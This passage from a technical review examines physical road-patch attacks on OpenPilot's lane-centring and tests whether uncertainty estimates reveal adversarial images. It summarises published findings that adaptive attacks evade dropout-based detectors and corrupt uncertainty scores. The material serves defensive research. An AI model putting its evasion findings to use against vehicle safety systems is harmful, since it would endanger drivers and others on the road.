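Jiao and colleagues plot one attacked frame in which their desired path does not bend to the left. The left line may have been more uncertain than the right in that frame, or the curve fit may have given less weight to distant points where the lines bent most. They do not report the uncertainties of the two lines separately.

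### Memory, steering and braking

The system also keeps the last seven frames, which cover 0.35 seconds. If confidence in the current frame is too low, it uses the lane points from the frame with the highest confidence. Jiao and colleagues justify using an earlier frame by noting that each planned path reaches about 100 metres ahead, while the car moves only a few metres between frames.

This should help against a brief disturbance, but a road patch lasts longer. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 7 metres in 0.35 seconds, while one of the patches they describe was 96 metres long and took almost five seconds to cross. After the first few frames, the memory contains only frames affected by the patch. The printed procedure also stores the lane points without their variances, so it combines points from an earlier frame with the uncertainty of the current one.

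The controller receives the desired path and the two bounded lines. At each step of its simulation, its cost depends on

$$p_{\text{desired}} - y, \qquad e^{-(p_L - y)}, \qquad e^{\,p_R - y},$$

where $y$ is the car's lateral position. The two exponential terms grow as the car approaches or crosses a bounded line. Further terms penalize errors in heading, fast turning and aggressive steering.

The size of the uncertainty matters here because a narrower corridor increases the penalty for leaving the middle. But if the two lines are equally uncertain and their terms have equal weight, the penalty is still lowest halfway between the detected lines, even if the patch has shifted them.

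Finally, the car brakes when the combined confidence is below the threshold. In the published procedure, the system first replaces the current confidence with the highest one in memory. A single high-confidence frame therefore delays braking until that frame drops out of memory, about 0.3 seconds or 6 metres later. The preprint by Jiao and colleagues uses the current confidence for this test, so the car would brake at once. The preprint's procedure also lowers the target speed straight to the permitted minimum or below, whereas the published one lowers it in steps and stops at the minimum.

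The published procedure has another problem, which also appears in the preprint. According to the text, the planner should use the uncertainty when confidence is low, but the pseudocode returns the original OpenPilot path whenever confidence is below the threshold. A system built from the pseudocode as printed would therefore switch off the uncertainty-based path during an attack. The condition is probably a misprint, because the explanation and the formula for $p_{\text{desired}}$ both fit the text.

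### Results on recorded images and in simulation

The first test used recorded images of a straight four-lane highway. Jiao and colleagues used a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where the steering would have taken it, then adjusted each image to match that position. Without a patch, both systems stayed in the middle of the lane. With the patch, the original OpenPilot strayed by more than 1.5 metres. The new system reduced the maximum deviation by about 66.8%, which would leave roughly half a metre. It performed worse without the seven-frame memory.

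For the second test, they connected OpenPilot to the driving simulator LGSVL, where steering and braking both affected what the camera saw next. The car's target speed was 20 metres per second. They placed the patch at three positions and varied the share of its pixels that the attacker could change. The table shows how much less the car deviated than it did with the original OpenPilot.

| Position of the patch | 25% of pixels changeable | 50% of pixels changeable | 75% of pixels changeable | All pixels changeable |
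|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 61.07% | 55.34% | 66.44% | 59.33% |
| 80 m | 66.07% | 76.72% | 90.76% | 66.96% |
| 120 m | 65.74% | 71.93% | 82.24% | 76.15% |

Jiao and colleagues summarize this as an improvement of 55% to 90%. The reduction averages 70% over the twelve settings and exceeds 80% in only two. It is smallest for the nearest patch, averaging 61% compared with about 75% for the other two positions. It does not rise or fall steadily with the share of pixels. Each setting has a single figure, and the paper does not show how much repeated runs varied, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

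The original OpenPilot strayed by 0.8 to 1.2 metres in these tests, enough to leave a highway lane, while the new system strayed by 0.1 to 0.4 metres and would have stayed in the lane. On a local road, where Sato and colleagues set the limit at 0.285 metres, a deviation of 0.4 metres would still take the car out of its lane.

### Did the uncertainty estimate cause the improvement?

The tests are good evidence that the system as a whole reduces the effect of this patch. They are much weaker evidence that the uncertainty estimate helps, because Jiao and colleagues changed many parts of OpenPilot at once. They added the bounds, the weighted path, the memory, the new controller cost and the braking, and they reversed the response to low confidence. They tested only the memory separately.

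Braking may account for part of the improvement in the simulator. With a constant steering error, the car's sideways displacement after a given time grows roughly with the square of its speed, so slowing from 20 to 15 metres per second would reduce it by about 44%, whatever the network's uncertainty. The benefit over a whole patch is less clear, because a slower car also spends longer on the patch. The recorded images, however, fixed the car's speed, so braking can hardly explain the 66.8% reduction there. Most of that reduction must come from the changes to planning and steering, but the variances may still have contributed little to it.

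The designer could test whether the uncertainty estimates help by replacing every estimated standard deviation with the same constant and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The weighted path would then be the midpoint between the fitted lane lines. If the car still deviated as little, the estimates would have contributed nothing in those tests.

Jiao and colleagues also do not report whether the total uncertainty correlates with the error of the lane points, with or without the attack. Their evidence that uncertainty rises near the patch is a general observation and a plot of selected frames. They report the car's deviation but not the error that the attack causes in the network's output. Their results are compatible with a total standard deviation that doubles near every patch, whether the patch is strong or weak.

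The system also does not use the variance to detect the attack, so it would ignore even a tenfold rise as long as the confidence score stayed above the threshold. The variance and the confidence score both come from networks that process the attacked image, the same weakness that silenced the Camry's lane departure warning. The confidence score fell in these experiments, but the attacker had no reason to prevent that, since the patch targeted the original OpenPilot.

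Jiao and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, which is one designed to get around the defence. This is a gap in the evaluation, because an attacker who can study a car of the same model would also know about the defence, and could look for a patch that bends the detected lane lines while keeping the confidence score high.

The one-standard-deviation bounds offer limited protection even on ordinary frames. If errors are normally distributed, the ranges contain only about 68% of the true points. The planner uses only the inner edge of each range, and the true line lies beyond that edge about 84% of the time. Errors caused by an attack do not follow this distribution. If the patch moves the left line outward by 0.50 metres, the corridor stays inside the true lane only where the standard deviation is at least 0.50 metres. Jiao and colleagues did not measure how often the bounds held.

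False alarms are another open question, as Jiao and colleagues give no rate for them. The new system drove normally without a patch in the recorded highway scene, but that was one straight road. Worn paint, heavy rain or a junction could also lower the confidence score, and a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway endangers the traffic behind it.

### Later work on lane-centring attacks

The later paper *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) uses the same road patch to test measures of lane detection that reflect how well the car drives. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) instead uses lane detection as a defence. Its system compares the lane lines with the car's estimated position to detect and respond to attacks on that estimate.

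In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary safeguards in a newer version of OpenPilot (0.9.7). They changed the network's output by amounts that earlier attacks had produced, rather than placing a patch in the scene. Without safeguards, every simulated run under attack ended in an accident. The table shows how many steering-attack accidents each safeguard prevented.

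| Safeguard | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Automatic braking with an independent sensor | 40.83% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 48.33% |
| Driver who reacts after 1 second | 77.50% |
| Driver (2.5 seconds), command limits and automatic braking with an independent sensor | 53.33% |

Braking alone prevented two in five accidents without any estimate of uncertainty. This makes it more plausible that braking contributed to the simulator results of Jiao and colleagues, though the two studies are only loosely comparable. The automatic brake in the newer study reacted to a car ahead, and it prevented lane departures mainly because the attacked car was accelerating toward that car.

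Chen and colleagues also found that safeguards can interfere with each other. When an attack disturbed both the steering and the distance to the car ahead, a driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents. Adding command limits and independent automatic braking lowered this to 51.67%, because the automatic braking overrode the driver. A system that brakes when confidence is low could create the same conflict.

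### OpenPilot without lane lines

OpenPilot has since moved away from the design that Jiao and colleagues modified. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, in 2021 the company began shipping driving models that did not refer to lane lines. From version 0.9.6, according to *openpilot 0.9.7*, the network directly predicts a desired curvature, which determines how sharply the car turns. Version 0.9.7 also feeds the previous prediction back into the network to make the steering smoother.

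Before the *0.10.0 Release* of August 2025, openpilot used model predictive control, first to steer the car and later to supply the target actions for training. *openpilot 0.10* describes how comma.ai removed it from steering altogether and trained the driving network with a world model, a second network that has learned how driving scenes unfold. Version 0.11, which *comma.ai openpilot* dates to March 2026, trains the driving network entirely in a learned simulation.

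These changes remove the places where the 2021 method connects to OpenPilot. Steering no longer depends on a confidence-weighted average of lane lines that a planner could replace, or on a controller cost that could include the bounds. The changes do not make OpenPilot safe from road patches, since the network still steers by camera images. Chen and colleagues found that version 0.9.7 could not tolerate errors in the predicted curvature.

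A designer could still estimate the variance of the predicted curvature with a variance output and dropout, but deciding how to use that estimate would be harder. When a lane line is uncertain, the system can at least move it inward, toward the middle of the lane. Uncertainty in the curvature doesn't indicate which way the car should steer.

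## Whether uncertainty rises with the error an attack causes

Jiao and colleagues did not report whether the total uncertainty of a lane point grows with the error that the patch causes in it. A tester with a simulator or recorded footage can check this by taking a frame, applying the same kind of attack at increasing strength, and recording the attack-induced error $e$ and the uncertainty $u$ each time. A plot of $u$ against $e$ for many frames then shows whether larger errors come with larger uncertainty. Rank correlation and the area under the detection curve measure different aspects of this relationship.

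### Rank correlation and the detection curve

Rank correlation compares two orderings. The tester numbers the cases from smallest to largest error, then again from smallest to largest uncertainty. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two positions of case $i$, and no two cases are tied, Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ cases is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if the errors and uncertainties have the same ordering, near 0 if their orderings are unrelated, and −1 if one ordering is the reverse of the other. Suppose a patch at five strengths causes errors of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.80 metres, and the total uncertainty $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is 0.06, 0.10, 0.18, 0.35 and 0.30 metres. Only the last two uncertainties are out of order, so the sum of the squared rank differences, $\sum d_i^2$, is 2 and $\rho = 0.9$.

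The detection curve shows how well an alarm would work if it flagged every image whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. At each threshold, the alarm catches some share of the attacked images and wrongly flags some share of the unattacked ones. Plotting the first share against the second for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under it is the AUROC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen unattacked one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three attacked images have uncertainties of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.35 and two unattacked images have 0.05 and 0.12, the attacked image has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the network tends to be more certain about attacked images than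 about unattacked ones.

The invented score P from earlier would have an AUROC of 1, even though it was the same for the weak patch and the strong one. A tester can detect this fault with rank correlation only by leaving out the unattacked frames. If half the frames are unattacked, and so have an attack-induced error of zero, the difference between unattacked and attacked frames is enough to produce a rank correlation of about 0.93 over the whole set.

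If the unattacked images all show a dry road at noon, an uncertainty that rises on any difficult image will look like a good attack detector. The comparison set should therefore include frames with glare, rain and worn paint. It should also include images with random noise of the same size as the attack, to show whether the uncertainty responds to the specific changes the attacker chose or to any change in the pixels.

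### Passes that scatter and passes that move together

The main reason to expect uncertainty to rise with the error is Smith and Gal's hypothesis that attacked images lie outside the region covered by the training data, where the passes need not agree. In the earlier invented lane point example, the five predictions disagreed, scattering around 2.30 metres, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ rose from 0.052 to 0.346 metres.

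But the attack could also shift all five predictions by the same amount. Suppose it adds 0.50 metres to each of the original predictions, so that they become 2.28, 2.32, 2.30, 2.29 and 2.31 metres, and the predicted data standard deviation stays at 0.05 metres. The average is again 2.30 metres and the error 0.50 metres. But the model variance is still 0.0002 m², so $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ stays at 0.052 metres, and the true line is almost ten standard deviations from the prediction.

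The unit that sums $n$ pixel values shows why an attacker may produce such a common shift without trying to. Let each pass have its own weights, which differ from the average weights by random amounts of typical size $s$, and let the average weights all have magnitude $m$. The attacker wants to move the average prediction, so each pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its average weight. Then

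$$\text{shift of the average} = \epsilon m n, \qquad \text{added spread between passes} \approx \epsilon s \sqrt{n} .$$

The contributions to the shift all have the same sign, so they add up, while the differences between passes mostly cancel out. With 10,000 pixels, and weights that differ between passes by as much as their average size ($s = m$), the added spread is 1% of the shift, or 0.005 metres for a shift of 0.50 metres.

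Random noise of the same amplitude instead moves the average by about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$ and adds a spread of about $\epsilon s\sqrt{n}$, so for $s = m$ the disagreement is as large as the error. An uncertainty estimate can therefore follow the error closely under random noise but miss most of it when an attacker chooses the direction. The 1% result shows only that a large error can occur without a large disagreement. It is not a forecast for real networks, which are not linear and whose units can amplify disagreement on unfamiliar images.

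### Why entropy can rise and then fall

Classification poses its own problem because class probabilities must sum to one. Smith and Gal point out that an attack usually lowers the probability of the current class or raises that of a chosen wrong one, which tends to reduce the entropy as a side effect.

A classifier choosing between a stop sign and a speed limit sign might correctly give the stop sign a probability of 0.95 before an attack, with a predictive entropy of 0.20 nats. As the attack grows stronger, the probability falls to 0.50, where the entropy peaks at 0.69 nats. If the attack continues until the probability is 0.05, the entropy returns to 0.20 nats, although the label is now wrong. The uncertainty is highest where the label changes, then falls as the error in the probabilities keeps growing.

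Splitting the entropy does not remove this limit, since mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. If the averaged prediction gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99, the predictive entropy is 0.056 nats, and the mutual information can be no higher. The uncertainty in lane positions has no such limit, because the passes can disagree by any amount whatever their average is.

The curve may also explain why the type of attack matters. A one-step method such as FGSM often leaves the image near the point where the label changes, while an iterative method such as PGD can push it well past that point.

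### The early evidence for a rise

In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) tested four kinds of Bayesian network on handwritten digits from MNIST. One used dropout, and the other three approximated the posterior with normal distributions over the weights. They ran FGSM against each network's average prediction over 100 sampled sets of weights, then measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of samples that do not predict the most common label.

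All three uncertainty measures rose and accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger. The measures also rose when Rawat and colleagues attacked an unrelated network and fed the resulting images to the Bayesian networks, as an attacker without access to the target's weights would have to do. The researchers concluded that Bayesian networks could be used to detect attacks.

Their control with random noise weakens that conclusion. Under noise, the uncertainty measures behaved much as they did under attack, but accuracy fell more slowly for most of the networks. A given level of uncertainty therefore came with more errors under attack than under noise, as expected from the linear example. A tester who had learned from noisy images how many errors to expect at a given uncertainty would have expected too few under attack. The attacks were also crude. The scatter plots use an attack with $\epsilon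 = 0.5$ on pixel values from 0 to 1, which can turn a black pixel grey. The networks also sometimes gave low uncertainty for meaningless images, such as random pixels with the same averages as real digits.

Smith and Gal designed a better control. They created images halfway between digits of different classes in two ways. Blending the pixels lays one digit over the other, producing an image unlike anything in the training data. Blending in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images from a few numbers, produces a plausible but ambiguous digit. Across 3,000 such midpoints, predictive entropy did not distinguish the two kinds. Mutual information was high for the overlaid digits and low for the ambiguous ones, as it should be if it measures unfamiliarity.

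The same representation showed gaps, places far from any real digit where the dropout network confidently classified meaningless shapes, in one case as a 2. Smith and Gal suggest that attacks exploit these gaps, and they found that combining several dropout networks closed some of them.

They then used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer and applied dropout only there, with 20 passes per image. The unattacked images included some with random noise. Besides FGSM, they used the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD) and a version of it with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The table gives the AUROC of the dropout network for the weaker of two attack strengths.

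| Attack | Share of labels changed | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Iterative method with momentum | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Under the basic iterative method, the attacked image had lower entropy in 93% of pairs. Mutual information did better than chance in every row, and this result became the main evidence that model uncertainty can reveal an attack.

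Even taken at face value, an AUROC of 0.73 is too low for a usable alarm. If the scores of attacked and unattacked images follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that catches 90% of the attacks also flags 66% of the unattacked images. At 20 frames a second, that is about 13 false alarms a second.

### Errors in the code and stronger attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found that these results do not hold. The network's normalization layers used statistics from the test images, so the result for one image depended on the others in its batch. The code also cropped the noisy images wrongly and applied the softmax function twice. As a result, the network accepted the noisy images and rejected the clean and attacked ones, which made the detection curves look too good.

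All the earlier work that was re-examined applied softmax twice, a mistake that is easy to overlook. The network already outputs probabilities, but standard attack software is designed for logits and applies softmax again. With two classes, probabilities of 1 and 0 become 0.73 and 0.27. The attack then follows the gradient of the wrong function and can be much weaker than intended.

After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues plotted accuracy as they rejected a growing share of the most uncertain images. Accuracy stayed flat under the weakest attack and fell under stronger ones, whereas it would have risen if the uncertainty identified attacked images. Mutual information no longer had the advantage over total uncertainty that Smith and Gal had reported.

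In another case, a faulty attack made networks look far more robust than they were. Earlier researchers had reported that networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 97% of PGD-attacked digits correctly. But their code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the average prediction, and numerical overflow turned many gradients into zero. With a correct attack, Feng and colleagues measured an accuracy of 2.2%.

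They also ran their own tests with four methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout, variational inference over the weights, and function-space variational inference, which fits a distribution over the network's outputs rather than its weights. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the whole network but tried only to make its labels wrong, ignoring its uncertainty. Half the test images were clean and half were attacked.

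The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If every clean image is classified correctly and every attacked one wrongly, random rejection scores 50%. Rejecting the attacked images first scores about 85%, and rejecting the clean ones first about 15%. Feng and colleagues give these limits as 87.5% and 12.5% because they treat the curves as straight lines.

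| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 76.2% | 47.7% | – | – |
| Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 75.3% | 31.9% | 77.0% | 22.9% |
| Variational, weights | 75.0% | 35.3% | 62.0% | 30.7% | 82.4% | 19.8% |
| Variational, functions | 88.5% | 38.8% | 69.6% | 30.9% | 85.2% | 20.8% |

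Under the one-step attack, rejecting uncertain images helped every method. Part of the high scores comes from attacked images that the networks still classified correctly. For function-space variational inference on MNIST, these were 42% of the attacked images. Rejecting images at random would have scored about 71% for that method, which is lower than rejecting them by uncertainty.

Under PGD, all but one score is below 50%, and several are close to the worst possible. The networks were more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones, so rejecting uncertain images removed mainly correct answers. The exception is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, at 63.2%. A better approximation of the posterior may therefore help, though even this method scored slightly below chance on FashionMNIST. Random noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack's limit caused hardly any errors,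 and every method scored at least 97.9% on a mixture of clean and noisy images.

These results are strong evidence against using predictive entropy to detect iterative attacks on a classifier, but weaker evidence against using mutual information. Feng and colleagues used only total uncertainty in their tests because model uncertainty had not helped in the corrected cats-and-dogs experiment. That experiment used a single network with dropout only in its last layers, so the pretrained part could not contribute any disagreement. A full ensemble might do better, but its mutual information still could not exceed its predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues also measured whether uncertainty separates attacked images from clean ones, not whether it grows with the size of the error.

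### CLIP grows more certain under attack

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in CLIP, a much larger network. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest one, so it can handle classes it wasn't trained on. They attacked it on 16 data sets, from pets and aircraft to satellite images, using PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. No attack could change a pixel by more than 1/255 of the full range.

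CLIP's average accuracy fell from 64.5% to 3.5% under PGD, 4.1% under Carlini–Wagner and 0.5% under AutoAttack. Its predictive entropy also fell on most of the data sets under all three attacks. The attacks targeted only the label, so entropy can fall even when the attacker doesn't know it is being monitored.

To split the uncertainty, Lu and colleagues interpret CLIP's output as a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. If $c_k$ is the similarity between the image and the description of class $k$, measured from −1 to 1, the evidence for that class is

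$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{c_k + 1}{\tau'}\right), \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \alpha_k ,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\tau'$ is a scaling constant. The data part is the average entropy of class probabilities drawn from this distribution, and the model part is

$$u_{\text{model}} = \frac{C}{\alpha_0 + C} ,$$

which is high when the total evidence is low. This split needs only one pass, but it is not the entropy rule from earlier, and its two parts do not add up to the predictive entropy.

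Under this formula, an attack could lower the model part. An attacker who moves the image closer to a wrong description increases $\alpha_k$ for that class. If the other similarities together fall by less, the total evidence rises and the model part drops, as it would for a more familiar image. Lu and colleagues report that attacks distorted both parts, in ways that varied between data sets.

With CLIP's usual scaling constant of 0.01, the evidence is so large that the model part is practically zero, so they calculate it with 0.07 and add a smoothing function. This can change the order of the values, although they argue that it changes only their size. For example, if one image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.10 to two descriptions and another has 0.28 to both, the first has more total evidence with a constant of 0.01, but the second has more with 0.07. Their results for the model part may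 therefore depend on this choice. The fall in predictive entropy does not, because they calculate it directly from the class probabilities.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues retrain CLIP's image network on attacked images with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x_{\text{adv}}) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big) .$$

The first term trains the network to give the attacked image the right label. The second trains it to make the whole distribution for the attacked image, including its total evidence, resemble the one for the clean image. The table shows average accuracy over the 16 data sets.

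| Version of CLIP | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Retrained with the first term only | 43.8% | 29.9% | 28.7% |
| Retrained with both terms | 54.2% | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| Both terms, with the two distributions swapped in the second | 36.7% | 25.0% | 24.4% |

The second term recovers about half of the clean accuracy lost in ordinary retraining. But it fails on some unusual images, such as the satellite pictures of EuroSAT, where accuracy under PGD was 3.0% with both terms and 11.9% with only the first.

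Lu and colleagues report that retraining largely stopped the fall in entropy and improved how well uncertainty identified wrong labels. But the loss trains the network to predict the same distribution for the attacked image as for the clean one, not to raise its uncertainty with the error the attack causes. If training succeeded completely, the attack would cause no error, and the uncertainty could not reveal the attack. The method therefore mainly makes the output more robust, and a planner would still need an estimate of how large the remaining errors are.

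### Attacked depth estimates

For continuous outputs, Amini and colleagues come closest to the plot described at the start. They ran FGSM at increasing strength against their networks for estimating depth in indoor photographs. As the attack got stronger, every method's error rose, and so did the evidential network's uncertainty. They present this as a sign that the uncertainty estimate responds to altered images, not as a defence.

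The result supports the idea that regression avoids the problem of falling entropy, because an attack can make a wall look closer without making the network more certain about where the wall is. But FGSM is also the attack that raised uncertainty in the classifiers, so this experiment cannot show what an iterative attack on depth would do. Average uncertainty and average error both rise with $\epsilon$, but this does not prove that uncertainty follows error within an image. Uncertainty could rise by the same amount for every pixel, including those whose depth the attack barely changed.

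With a value for every pixel, the tester can compute two rank correlations between error and uncertainty. The first uses all the pixels of a single attacked image and shows whether uncertainty is higher where the damage is greater. The second uses one average per image at each attack strength and shows whether uncertainty rises with the overall damage. Both can also be computed for the 192 lane points in OpenPilot. However, error and uncertainty probably both grow with distance from the car, so they could be correlated within a frame even if the patch had no effect on the uncertainty. Comparing each point with itself at different patch strengths avoids this problem.

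### Stop signs in fog and behind patches

For *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five object detectors at NIST. The detectors had different designs but were all trained on the same photographs. They processed camera images from a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour in the driving simulator CARLA. For each frame, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five probabilities the detectors gave for a stop sign. They call the standard deviation a heuristic substitute for the detectors' unknown uncertainties.

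The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, from a fully visible sign to one that was hard to make out. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather, harmless obstacles such as trees, poles and pedestrians, and attacks from earlier research, including graffiti and a printed patch on the sign. A scenario counted as a pass if the mean probability reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it would need to stop on a dry road.

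Many scenarios passed, with the detectors agreeing more closely as the car approached. Fog and darkness reduced performance the most. Obstructions made the detectors disagree more and delayed detection, and an obstruction combined with bad weather was worse still. A limited set of drives with a real car showed a similar loss of performance.

In the study, disagreement between detectors rises when conditions make a sign hard to recognize. The result is less encouraging as a test of whether disagreement reveals attacks, because weather serves as the naturally difficult control. If fog raises disagreement more than tampering with the sign does, an alarm based on disagreement will go off in fog. That may be acceptable for a car that only needs to slow down when it cannot detect signs reliably, but the alarm would not show whether someone had attacked the car.

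Vassilev and colleagues set any probability below 0.20 to zero when they calculate the standard deviation, so the standard deviation also cannot keep rising as detection gets worse. The table gives an invented example.

| Probabilities from the five detectors | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

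The disagreement peaks when some detectors detect the sign and others miss it. When all five miss it, which is the most dangerous case, the standard deviation is the same as for a perfect detection. This is another example of the common shift, this time with a missing object. The mean reveals the failure because the tester knows that there is a stop sign. A car on the road lacks this information, so it cannot distinguish a sign that all five detectors miss from an empty roadside.

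The patches also came from earlier work and were not designed to fool these five detectors together. Detectors with different designs probably respond differently to such a patch, which increases their disagreement. A patch optimized against the average of all five would have an effect closer to the linear example, where the predictions move together.

### Expectations by task and attack

For a classifier, whether uncertainty rises seems to depend more on the number of steps in the attack than on the method of estimating uncertainty. Uncertainty usually rises under a one-step attack such as FGSM, so an alarm triggered by high uncertainty may catch some of these attacks. Under iterative attacks, predictive entropy often falls as the label becomes wrong, in networks as different as a small digit classifier and CLIP. A designer who tests only with FGSM will therefore expect uncertainty to rise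 under the most damaging attacks, when it often falls. Flagging unusually certain predictions instead would work poorly, because it would also flag many clear, ordinary images, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping a few steps earlier.

Object detection has the same problems as classification, and an attack can also make a detector miss the object entirely. Disagreement between detectors is most useful when the damage is intermediate and some of them still find the sign. For a physical attack seen from a moving car, this stage may last long enough to be useful, because the car passes through a range of distances and angles as it approaches the sign.

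For lane positions and depth, uncertainty has a better chance in principle of rising with the error, because nothing forces the variance down as the error grows. There is less evidence, however, and it comes mainly from the one-step attack on depth and from Jiao and colleagues' observation that uncertainty was relatively large near the road patch. Neither rules out the common shift, in which all passes move to the same wrong answer. A patch that covers or imitates lane paint gives every pass the same misleading line, so the passes could plausibly agree on a wrong position.

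All of these attacks aimed only at the output. An attacker who also works on the uncertainty estimate can be expected to do better.

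## Testing and hardening the estimate against an informed attacker

A network computes its output and its uncertainty from the same image, so someone who can alter the image can alter both. An adaptive attacker does this deliberately, using knowledge of how the network estimates its uncertainty.

### False certainty and false alarm

An attacker can lower the uncertainty estimate or raise it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls the first an overconfidence attack and the second an underconfidence attack.

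False certainty hides errors. A planner that relies on a narrow interval around a wrong lane position will steer by that position, and a person who reviews only uncertain cases will never see the error. A false alarm makes a system discard good outputs. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has to recheck tumour outlines that were correct. A car might brake on a clear motorway or hand over to the driver unnecessarily.

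In the lane-centring system of Jiao and colleagues, an attacker could steer the car by falsely raising the uncertainty of one line. In the earlier example with correctly detected lines, such an imbalance moved the weighted path 0.49 metres off centre. With a combined confidence of 0.2, the desired path would still shift by 0.39 metres. A test that measures only errors in the detected lines would miss this attack.

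### The dropout detector of 2017

Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017 to detect attacks by the disagreement between dropout passes. They expected an ordinary image to get the same label whichever units were off, and an attacked one to get varying labels. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector along with nine others. For each image, it adds up the variances of the class probabilities over the passes,

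$$U(x) = \sum_y \operatorname{Var}_t\big(p_t(y)\big),$$

and flags the image if $U$ exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.02, which two classes reach if their probabilities each vary with a standard deviation of 0.1.

On MNIST's handwritten digits, the detector caught 96% of the images altered by FGSM and another early attack, with fewer than 1% false alarms. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger iterative attack that was not designed to evade the detector. The detector still caught 75% of the attacked digits and 95% of the attacked photographs from CIFAR-10.

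Carlini and Wagner next attacked the label and the detector together. In their first attempt, the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. They traced this to a numerical weakness in their attack, corrected it, and then fooled both the network and the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust.

The detector did force the attacker to make larger changes to the images. The average size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where it was close to becoming visible. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still could not see it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change was 0.13 per pixel for the digits and only 0.02 per colour value for the photographs. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences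 they had not completely broken.

Keeping the weights secret helped little. When the attacker had only a similar network trained on different digits, 90% of the attacks still worked. Increasing the size of the change by a further 15% raised this to 98%.

### Corrupting the uncertainty and leaving the label alone

Corrupting only the uncertainty estimate is easier than causing a misclassification, because the attacker does not have to push the image across a decision boundary. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, tested an attack that makes correct predictions look less certain and wrong ones more certain. The attack leaves every predicted label unchanged, so monitoring accuracy alone would not detect it.

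They measured the damage by accepting the images with the lowest estimated uncertainty first and recording the error rate among the accepted images. The table gives this error rate for ImageNet, averaged over all acceptance levels. The last column gives the error rate for accepting images at random, which equals the network's overall error rate. Colour values run from 0 to 1. The attacker did not know the target network's weights.

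| Network and uncertainty score | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.005$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, softmax probability | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% | 24.0% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% | 22.4% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax probability | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 passes | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 28.2% |

A change of 0.005 is little more than one intensity level in an 8-bit image. For the ResNet50 networks, it was enough to make accepting images based on their uncertainty let through more errors than accepting them at random. The attack degraded the MobileNetV2 scores less, partly because the attacker prepared it on copies of ResNet50. When the attacker used other architectures against the ensemble, the error rate at $\epsilon = 0.005$ was 18.2% instead of 27.9%.

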